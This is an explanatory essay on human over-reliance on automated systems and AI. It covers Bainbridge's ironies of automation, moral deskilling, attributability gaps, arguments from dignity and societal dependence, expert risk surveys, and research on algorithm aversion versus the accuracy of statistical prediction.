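# Over-reliance on automated systems and the loss of human control and moral judgement

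## What over-reliance is and how it weakens control

People rely on an automated system when they act on its output or leave a task to it. A pilot relies on an autopilot, a doctor on software that marks suspicious shadows on a scan, and a lawyer on a chatbot that looks up precedents. People over-rely on a system when they follow it although it is wrong, or leave it a task they should have done themselves. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began studying the problem decades ago in cockpits, control rooms and factories. It has since spread to offices, schools and private life through the use of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Their use has also heightened the worry that someone who routinely accepts a machine's recommendations about what ought to be done may remain formally in charge of the decision but no longer actually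 make it.

Relying too little on automation also does damage. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so reduced any benefit the controllers might have brought. Rejecting a system's output when it is right is under-reliance, and trying to cure over-reliance only by making people more suspicious will lead to more under-reliance.

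### Reliance and trust

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach her goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on circumstances as well as trust. An operator may trust a system fully and still leave it off because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand. A clerk with two hundred files to clear by evening may accept a program's scores while thinking poorly of the program. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the things besides trust that affect reliance. Low trust reported on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that people check a system's output.

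Trust still matters, because people rely on it when a system is too complicated to understand fully. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do; overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and distrust falls short of them. Trust should also be specific to particular functions rather than extend to the whole machine. A translator may have good reason to trust a program with a weather report but not with a contract. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that language models make this harder, because one fluent program handles almost any request and can seem competent at everything.

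The two halves of the definition of over-reliance call for different tests. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole even though she has the expertise to act differently. Inspecting the code is enough to show that she followed a wrong output. Whether she should have delegated the coding at all depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a failure does and what she would otherwise have done with her time. Both tests become hard to apply where people don't agree on what counts as a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is more difficult to detect when someone defers to a model on a life choice or an ethical question, and that it may have larger consequences there.

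They also distinguish over-reliance, which happens in particular instances, from dependence, a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the machine for her own judgement and learning. Someone who does every sum on a flawless calculator is dependent on it but never over-relies on it in the sense of accepting a wrong answer. She may still lose her ability to do mental arithmetic. This loss is called deskilling, a term that also covers people who never acquire a skill because a machine has always done the task.

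### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the field's vocabulary in 1997. They call over-reliance "misuse" and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They call the neglect or under-use of automation "disuse" and say false alarms are a common cause.

Designers get too many false alarms when they forget how rare the fault is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and that the alarm never misses a fault but sounds wrongly in one out of every hundred fault-free hours. Over a thousand hours, this seemingly good alarm will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm is being reasonable, but she will probably ignore the real one too.

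A further category is abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the automation doesn't. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If they are right, much of the blame for an operator's inattention belongs to whoever designed the job.

### Omission, commission and the tendencies behind them

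An operator who relies too much on an automated system can make an error of omission, missing a problem because the system did not flag it, or an error of commission, following a wrong prompt. For example, a writer using a spelling checker makes an error of omission if she overlooks a misspelt word that the checker missed, and an error of commission if she changes a correct word because the checker marked it.

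Researchers distinguish two tendencies that lead to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's cues over other available evidence, and automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system too little because it usually works. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They study the first failure after a run of correct performance, when a person has had the most reason to stop checking.

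Complacency and automation bias overlap. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey observed that researchers had mostly treated them separately, and proposed one model to explain both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for her attention. The complacent operator therefore seems less lazy than the word implies, because she is attending to the work that will certainly go wrong if she leaves it alone. She also need not make any error. If the system works all week, her neglect does no harm and probably nobody learns of it.

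### Levels of automation

A person's opportunity to make either error depends on what the machine does and what it leaves to her. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. A system can gather information, analyse it, select an action or carry the action out, each to a greater or lesser degree.

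A cooling valve in a chemical plant can be automated to different degrees. At the lowest level, a computer displays the temperature or warns that it is rising. A more automated system recommends opening the valve and lets the operator decide. The next levels open the valve once she approves, or unless she objects within thirty seconds. Beyond these, the system opens the valve and notifies her afterwards, and at the highest level it runs the cooling with nobody watching. Engineers have drawn up separate scales of automation for cars and for surgical robots.

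The operator's typical error changes as systems move from giving advice to acting by themselves. When a system gives advice, she tends to make errors of commission by following recommendations that are wrong. When it acts by itself, her main job is to notice problems, and her typical error is to miss them. Between these two, the operator approves or vetoes the system's actions, but this can give her less control than it appears to. If she approves every prompt within a second, the system is in effect fully automatic.

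Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply doing part of it for them. In training slides, NASA describes a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits while it works and greater trouble when it fails. As a remedy, NASA proposes transparency, meaning design that helps people keep track of what the automation is doing. A British psychologist had explained some decades earlier why the trouble grows with the degree of automation.

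### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) has become a standard starting point for the subject. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates everything he can. He leaves the operator whatever he cannot work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

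When experienced operators change a plant's setting by hand, they make few moves and the output passes smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring the automatic system may therefore be a novice again when she has to take over. She will also need more skill than usual, because something has probably failed, the plant needs unusual handling, and it will be hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

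The operator's understanding of the process decays in much the same way. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that people would remember much from classroom teaching without practice. She also saw that the harm might take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and bring skills that their successors won't have had the chance to learn.

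When an alarm sounds, even a well-practised operator lacks a picture of what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture, but an emergency does not allow time for this. Researchers call an operator who has lost track of the system and is slow to take over "out of the loop".

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments indicating that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms are broken. Some managers require operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

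The difficulty is worse when the machine makes decisions. The company installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check its steps while it works. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the machine because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear whether the operator's judgement is good enough to assess the results. Bainbridge writes, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." She adds that the job is dull yet highly responsible, and gives the operator no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility demands. At one plant she knew of, operators on the night shift would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

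She did not reject automation, but suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, giving them practice on a simulator. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her final irony is that the best automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may for that reason need the greatest investment in training the people who supervise them.

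The paper bases its argument on existing studies of skill, memory and attention. It contains no estimate of how much skill an operator loses, or how fast. The argument is stronger in some cases than in others. Rusty skills matter less when an operator can shut the process down with little loss and take time to think, which a pilot in flight cannot do.

### Authority without control

No one in this story takes authority away from the operator. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were entitled to change course at any time during those 24 hours. Authority depends on rules about who may decide and who must answer for the decision. To have control, a person must also know what the system is doing, be able to tell when it is going wrong, and be able to do something about it in time. Automation can erode all of these while the rules stay the same.

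A well-functioning system can speed up the loss of human control. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so that no trend is visible until it is too late to correct. This happened on a China Airlines flight when one engine lost power. The pilots were in command throughout, but the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate, which hid the problem from them. When they disengaged the autopilot, they found the aircraft rolling to the right and descending steeply, and it suffered extensive damage.

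Control can also weaken in office work, though less dramatically. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief in which a language model had made up six citations to cases that did not exist. The lawyers had full authority over the brief but did not exercise it over the citations. A hospital committee might keep the final say over who receives a scarce bed while approving, week after week, the order in which a program ranks the patients. If its members gradually stop noticing considerations that the ranking leaves out, they have suffered moral deskilling, a loss of skill in noticing, weighing and acting on moral considerations. Whether this happens is an empirical question that Bainbridge's argument about valves and dials does not settle.

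### When a supervisor improves on the machine

A small calculation with invented numbers shows that a machine checked by a competent person does not necessarily do better than the machine alone.

A machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person working alone gets 80 right, and she is as likely to be right where the machine fails as where it succeeds, so she would correctly answer 8 of the 10 questions it gets wrong. When she sees the machine's answers before giving her own, she corrects 4 of its 10 errors and wrongly overrides 5 of its 90 correct answers. Together they score 90 + 4 − 5 = 89, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

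| Who decides | Machine failures corrected (of 10) | Correct answers overridden (of 90) | Right answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Person alone, without advice | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Person with the machine's advice | 4 | 5 | 89 |
| Someone who always knows which of the two to believe | 8 | 0 | 98 |

A person and a machine together beat the machine alone only if the person corrects the machine's errors more often than she wrongly overrides it. The machine's advice saved this person from 13 of the 18 mistakes she would have made where the machine was right. But it also led her to get 4 answers wrong that she would have got right alone. Without those 4 errors from over-reliance, the pair would have scored 93.

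The rule becomes harder to satisfy as machines improve. If the machine gives 90 right answers for every 10 wrong ones, the supervisor has nine times as many chances to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, so she must be more than nine times as likely to override a given wrong answer as a given right one. The person in the example overrides 40 per cent of the wrong answers and between 5 and 6 per cent of the right ones. Her ratio is about seven, which is too low. If the machine were right 99 times in 100, she would need a ratio above 99.

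Under this definition of over-reliance, a person can over-rely more often and still score higher. If the person had followed the machine every time, she would have accepted 10 wrong answers instead of 6, but her score would have gone up by one. It is a mistake to follow a system when it is wrong, but following it every time can still be the best policy for someone who cannot tell when it is wrong.

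Counting errors also gives each one equal weight, though in practice they are seldom equally serious. Suppose the machine's uncorrected failures kill patients, while wrong overrides only delay treatment. The pair that scores 89 is preferable to the machine that scores 90 once a failure does more than one and a quarter times as much harm as a wrong override. The errors may also not be independent, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. The person would then contribute less than the 8 answers credited to her here.

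People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Some hold that dependence on machines erodes control and moral judgement, and that we should resist it even where the machine performs well. Others hold that handing a decision to a machine is often right, because a person who insists on deciding will make more mistakes and other people will suffer the consequences. A third group accepts automation only if it stays under meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who can answer for them.

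## The case that dependence erodes control and moral judgement

Those who would resist dependence even where the machine performs well can adapt Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose the skill to take over. They put the skill of judging what is right in place of the skill of running a plant. In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

1. Moral judgement is a skill. It consists of noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it, and acting on the result even under pressure.
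2. People acquire and keep skills by practising them, and get worse when they practise less.
3. When a machine makes moral decisions for people, they get less practice at making them.
4. So people who leave moral decisions to machines become worse at making them.
5. Supervising a machine that makes moral decisions takes the same skill as making them.
6. So the longer people leave such decisions to a machine, the less able they are to tell when it has decided badly, although they remain formally in charge.

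Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with 1, 2, 3 or 5.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling in a 2015 paper about new machines and human character. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, explains it in an essay based on two 2018 talks. He expects people to get less practice at making moral decisions as they delegate them to AI, but thinks they can avoid losing the skill if they make an effort. Vallor's title also pairs deskilling with "upskilling" and calls the future of character ambiguous.

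Green compares morality with flying. He says a whole flight could technically be automated, but airlines and pilots use the autopilot only for the uneventful stretches so that pilots stay in practice at takeoff and landing, which need the most skill. Green thinks much of morality could run on autopilot too, since most of us find it easy not to lie, steal or attack anyone. But we need our own skill to resist pressure to do evil or judge a complicated case.

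Leaving the routine decisions to machines and the hard ones to people is less simple in ethics than in flying. A pilot knows when she is about to land, but a moral difficulty often looks routine until somebody notices it, and noticing is part of the skill. Green remarks that we can never solve an ethical issue that we never notice. A benefits officer who leaves the ordinary files to a program will see only those it marks as difficult, so she will get no practice at spotting the difficulties it misses.

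Whether moral skill fades without practice (premise 2) and whether machines reduce that practice (premise 3) are empirical questions. Measurements of fading technical skill help to test premise 2 only if moral judgement fades in the same way as skill at flying or reading scans. Premise 3 depends on how much of a person's moral life the machine takes over. Green says that most of moral life happens in everyday dealings with other people, and a doctor who lets a program rank her patients still has to be fair to her colleagues and her children. That practice may or may not preserve her judgement on the ward. Machines might even add practice. Green suggests that AI could draw people's attention to ethical issues, or handle the easier problems so that people can work on the biggest ones.

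Premise 1, that moral judgement is a skill, is partly a claim about concepts. Someone who thinks morality consists of a few firm rules will regard moral judgement as knowledge rather than a skill, and lack of practice doesn't make anyone forget that torture is wrong. The premise is more plausible where rules conflict or don't cover the case.

One can also doubt that supervising takes the same skill as deciding (premise 5), since a diner can tell that a soufflé has collapsed even if she could never bake one. But bad moral decisions are seldom so obvious. If a court imprisons a man who would have done no harm, nobody can observe that he would have been harmless. Anyone supervising an automated system in such a case must judge the decision on its merits, which is very nearly the task she handed over to the system.

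### Moral complacency

A person can keep their moral skills but fail to use them. This moral complacency resembles the complacent monitoring that researchers have studied in cockpits, but it affects moral decisions. It sets in when a system is opaque, people trust it more than it deserves, and nobody is sure who is responsible for the result.

These conditions do more damage together than separately. A supervisor who trusted the system but could read its reasons might still notice a bad one. If she distrusted an opaque system, she would look for other evidence. If she knew that she alone would have to defend the decision, she would probably insist on reasons before signing. When all the conditions hold, she cannot inspect the system's reasons, does not suspect a mistake, and has colleagues who may already have checked.

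People can come to trust a system too much because it has a good record. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) observed that generative AI is nearly accurate, so people gradually lose their suspicion and end up trusting it for everything, although it can still make very large errors.

A possible example is American courts' use of COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), courts have often relied on the score alone, though the program's makers did not intend this. COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to reoffend. The company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms. If judges relied on the scores that heavily, they gave up much of their scrutiny, but this doesn't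 show that their moral attention slackened. They may have been short of time, or afraid of having to explain why they released someone with a high score.

Susienka also quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warned that people who supervise such systems may be reluctant to intervene. Yeung calls them "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because they take the blame when a system they only partly control fails. Formal responsibility may therefore do little to keep supervisors alert, because they lack the power to match it.

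### The attributability gap

Even an alert and skilled person may make a decision that is no longer fully hers. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A person is accountable for a decision if we can fairly blame or praise her for it, which requires that she knew what she was doing and had control over it. She is answerable for the decision if she can explain and justify it, and it is attributable to her if it expresses her values. Sometimes different people are responsible in these different ways, as when a manager takes the blame for a decision that her employee made.

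Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter with one post to fill and many applications. If she reads them herself, her choice expresses what she values in a candidate. She wants gender balance and diversity, occasionally puts team spirit first, and is wary of workaholics. But she is short of time, so she uses a program that ranks the applicants and recommends a few. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to diversity.

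Suppose Susan follows the program's recommendation without understanding which qualities were decisive. Zeiser calls the result an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and the person deciding has not endorsed those values as her own. The gap can occur even if Susan hires an excellent candidate. There may be no responsibility gap, since her employer could fairly blame her for carelessness. In Zeiser's view, Susan must have had some insight into the program's values, even if they happen to match her own.

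He proposes letting people inspect the values in a tool and endorse or adjust them. A designer might also build a tool that describes without recommending, but Zeiser warns that descriptions can undermine attributability too. For example, a program that merely lists which applicants are likely to leave within a year still nudges Susan towards valuing loyalty.

Offices had a similar problem before computers. Susan chooses on behalf of a company, and a written hiring policy would also bring in values that aren't hers, but she could read the policy and argue with whoever wrote it. Zeiser treats the gap as a matter of degree, which seems right, since the decision is less hers than it would have been. The gap can open the first time she accepts a recommendation she doesn't understand, whereas moral deskilling takes years to develop.

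### The argument from dignity

A defendant awaiting sentence has more reason than Susan's applicants to care whose values shaped the decision. Susienka argues that we owe him a person who bears the moral weight of that decision, even if a machine would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. She is concerned with life-changing decisions that fall to people who already have obligations to those affected, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. She mostly leaves aside autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, where people often have no time to take back control.

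Her argument rests on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. She holds that when a decision affects the core of someone's life, this respect requires somebody to endorse the judgement for him in particular, aware of what it will mean for him. A machine cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share our vulnerability. A judge who only reports the machine's output doesn't do it either, so the defendant gets less respect than we owe him, even if the sentence is correct.

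Susienka argues that a court which put everybody before the same unbiased machine would not be treating them as equals, because it would treat them all the same without recognising any of them. She also responds to the objection that her argument simply assumes AI systems aren't agents. She grants that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. Even if one could, she adds, it would not have the relationship that gave the judge her duty.

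The person who hands over a decision also loses a chance to question the rule behind it. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the man in front of her may ask whether the law is right, and Susienka fears that people who outsource such judgements will stop asking. She draws on John Dewey's idea that democracies start to break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for how they live together. The dignity argument overlaps here with the argument from lost practice, because people keep up the habits she wants to protect by using them.

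Having a person approve a machine's decision may not be a sufficient safeguard. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, but Zeiser notes that interpreters disagree about whether this right protects people from errors, keeps somebody responsible or upholds dignity. Susienka doubts that reviewers would often override a machine, because they are under pressure to conform and their employers bought it for efficiency. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones.

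Most of this is a moral claim, and it is the most durable part of the case because greater accuracy couldn't refute it. But it is also demanding, since a human judge who gets through forty defendants in a morning may not recognise any of them either. Susienka also overreaches when she claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A surgeon advising a patient about an operation relies on other patients' outcomes, and would be negligent not to. And some defendants would surely accept less recognition for a smaller chance of a wrong sentence.

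### When whole societies depend on machines

In the argument so far, each person could in principle stop delegating. The societal version is meant to show why they may not be able to.

In an invented example, one insurer has people decide every claim, at twenty minutes each, while another lets a program decide in seconds and cuts its prices. Customers move to the cheaper firm, and its rival has to copy it or shrink. If the program decides 10,000 claims a day, reviewing them all would take more than 400 people, since each can review 24 in an eight-hour day. Ten reviewers could check 2.4 per cent of the claims, or 0.24 per cent if business grew tenfold. The firm also has no reason to train people to decide claims by hand. Once the last people who used to do so have retired, it could not switch the program off without ceasing to pay claims.

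People in this story lost control of insurance without anyone choosing to give it up. Each firm made a sensible decision given what the other was doing, and each decision made the next one harder to avoid. This is what people mean by self-reinforcing dependence. Green describes how it could end with so few people having the relevant skills that hardly anyone can tell when the machines are making mistakes. He also thinks that specialised societies are efficient but brittle, because in a breakdown many people face tasks they have no training for.

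One expert who answered Saeri and colleagues wrote that over-reliance develops silently and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have built it in. Another expected people to come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not switch the agents off to find out what had gone wrong. A third pointed out that firms can ignore effective safeguards against over-reliance and have incentives to do so.

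Saeri and colleagues also mention a recent analysis according to which the spread of power in society depends on economies and states needing people's labour, thinking and consent. If machines supply these instead, strikes, consumer choices and votes may all count for less. People who still had the skill to take decisions back might then lack the leverage to do so.

Each of these steps is an empirical claim, and some may hold while others fail. Careless delegation can also put a firm at a competitive disadvantage, for instance when an insurer's program wrongly refuses thousands of claims and the courts make the insurer pay. One expert in the survey thought a little coordination would make the race among AI developers less intense, and that they could set up a mutual insurance company and police one another through it. Regulators can require firms to keep trained staff. The argument is strongest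 where errors stay hidden for a long time, because then neither customers nor courts will punish the firm that delegated too much.

### How experts rate the danger

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each of 24 risks, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

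"Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth among these top concerns but only twentieth by severity. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers delegating key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled", was not in the top five on either list. Health care stood out among the sectors that the experts rated highly vulnerable to over-reliance. Even assuming that governments and firms take pragmatic measures, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm.

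Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap between eighth and twentieth place may reflect concerns their severity scale doesn't fully capture. This seems likely for moral judgement. The scale lists ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy, but not a decline in people's ability to judge. An expert who feared moral deskilling could score it only through other harms she expected it to cause within five years. The category also includes emotional attachment to chatbots, so it is wider than over-reliance in the sense of following a wrong output.

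The percentages deserve caution. The respondents were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters. Some had put themselves forward, which may have favoured the more worried, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Their answers are evidence of what informed people fear, but do not measure whether anyone's judgement has declined.

### Skills that societies have given up

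The obvious objection, which Green raises himself, is that people have always given up skills, mostly to their benefit. Few people in rich countries could run a subsistence farm, or hunt and fish well enough to survive, and Green calls this partly a good thing because it frees them for more complex work. People have also delegated moral decisions. Green notes that because specialists make and enforce laws, most citizens have to think less about their moral choices than they would in anarchy. Handing some of those choices to machines may be one more step of the same kind.

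A defender can reply that moral judgement is the skill we use to decide which skills to give up. A society that gave up farming could recognise the mistake and learn to farm again, but one that gave up moral judgement might be unable to recognise that anything was wrong. Also, when a family moves to the city and forgets how to farm, farmers elsewhere still know how, whereas a machine that replaces the last people to practise a skill may leave nobody who has it.

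This reply is a convincing argument against giving up all moral judgement, which hardly anyone proposes, but a weaker one against giving up part of it. Hospital committee members who approve a program's ranking of patients may still have enough judgement, from the rest of their work and lives, to see whether the arrangement is fair. It would be safer, though, if some of them still ranked patients by hand now and then, since otherwise the hospital might have nobody left who could tell whether a ranking is fair or just what they are used to.

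## The case for letting machines decide

If a hospital's program ranks patients better than its committee does, but the committee still ranks some patients by hand to stay in practice, those patients will get worse decisions than the others. Their health suffers so that the committee can keep its skill, and probably nobody asked for their consent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of hospitals diagnoses 20,000 patients a year, and that its doctors get 8 per cent of the diagnoses wrong while a program would get 6 per cent wrong. Leaving the diagnoses to the doctors then means 400 more wrong diagnoses a year. There may be good reasons to accept this, but defenders of human judgement have to say what they are. One possible reason is that doctors keep up their skills, but that is unlikely to console a patient whose tumour they missed. The same reasoning would apply to driverless cars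 if they crash less often than human drivers do.

The victims of under-reliance are also harder to see. If a hospital declines to use a better machine, patients keep dying at the usual rate, and nobody can tell which of them the machine would have saved. A death caused by a machine's mistake, by contrast, has an identifiable victim and usually leads to an inquiry.

Fairness can also be a reason to let machines decide. A clerk may decide the same application differently on Monday and Friday, whereas a fixed formula gives identical files identical answers. Susienka objects that treating everyone the same does not amount to recognising each person, but a tired clerk who turns down an applicant hasn't given them much recognition either.

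### Formulas against experts

All of this assumes that the machine errs less, and the evidence that it can is older than modern AI. Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts about a person and forms a judgement, from statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a formula always combines the facts in the same way. A simple formula for parole might multiply a prisoner's age and number of earlier convictions by fixed weights and add the results, using the weights that would have predicted most accurately for past prisoners.

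In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing predictions made by formulas with those made by people, on matters including academic performance and parole violations. He showed that the formulas outperformed the people, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*. Grove and Meehl later concluded from 136 studies, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, that the formula almost always does at least as well as the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average in predicting human health and behaviour. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

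So in more than half of the studies, the expert did about as well as the formula or better. But even a tie can favour the formula, since it is usually cheaper and frees the expert for other work. Formulas probably succeed partly because they give the same fact the same weight every time. People seem better at gathering information than at combining it, and many formulas depend on them to gather it. The model that Dietvorst and colleagues built to predict the success of business students used ratings of each applicant's interview and essay. If people lost the ability to judge interviews, a model like this would get worse too.

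These studies also needed an outcome to check each prediction against. Researchers can find out whether a prisoner broke parole, but they have no similar way to find out whether he deserved another year in prison. A parole board has to predict what he will do and also decide how much risk justifies keeping him locked up. The long record of statistical prediction supports handing the prediction to a machine, but leaves open who should make the rest of the decision.

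### Algorithm aversion

People often choose human judgement even when they have seen a formula do better. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and ran five studies to find out what causes it. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class, using eight facts about each. The experimenters divided them at random into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the results, another saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentile points of the student's actual rank.

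Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The researchers found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another person's forecasts, and when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison the difference could easily be due to chance.

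In the first study, the model's forecasts were off by 22 percentile points on average, which gave participants reason to think it was poor, but their own forecasts were off by nearly 27. People who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change participants' confidence in themselves.

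The stakes were only a few dollars, and the participants were not professionals with a career to protect. Professionals might be even more averse to algorithms, because participants were readier to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Aversion is not universal, however. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The findings are compatible if people trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see them fail. Consistent with this, people in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

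This makes it harder to have people supervise machines, because a good supervisor looks for errors and will find some. One remedy is to give people a little influence. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The paper also cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

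### What people gain by giving up a task

People who hand a task to a machine may lose the ability to do it themselves. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, accepts that this is plausible but denies that it is always bad. He gives the example of his household budgeting, which bores him and which he had repeatedly failed to keep up. His bank now sorts his spending automatically and suggests ways to save. He no longer tries to keep track in his head, and he saves more money.

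Danaher argues for judging dependence case by case. He asks whether a task is valuable in itself or only for its results, how far the loss of ability is likely to spread, and how likely the person is to be without the machine. Splitting a restaurant bill matters only for the result, so a machine may as well do it. A loving message is different if its value lies in the sender thinking of her partner at that moment. Danaher advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is slight.

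Giving up one task can also increase a person's autonomy elsewhere. Danaher uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, on which a person needs reasons she can understand, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Someone facing ten thousand films may choose better from twenty that suit her tastes. Danaher is more worried about manipulation, because commercial companies build most assistants, and he thinks some of the risks call for regulation. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) agree that a programmer who writes better code with an assistant may lose some of her ability to code alone without any real loss of autonomy. But they think losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious.

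Danaher writes about personal life and deliberately leaves aside public uses of AI and the outsourcing of moral decisions. If we apply his test to a judge, we have to ask whether sentencing is more like splitting a bill or sending a loving message. If only the right sentence matters, the more accurate machine should choose it. But if Susienka is right that we owe the defendant somebody's attention, part of the value comes from having a person decide. The test shows where the two sides disagree, but not which is right.

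### Tragic choices

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a harm for which we cannot fairly hold any person responsible. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome these gaps, though most writers want to close them.

Danaher has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and fulfilling one does not cancel the other. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will fail someone whatever she does. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compares moral conflicts to conflicts between desires rather than beliefs. If two of my beliefs conflict and I find out which is true, I drop the other. But if I want to spend the summer in two places and choose one, I may still regret missing the other. Williams thinks an unmet obligation can leave regret in the same way. Danaher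 expects such conflicts to be common, because values such as freedom and equality can't be measured on a single scale and no person can replace another.

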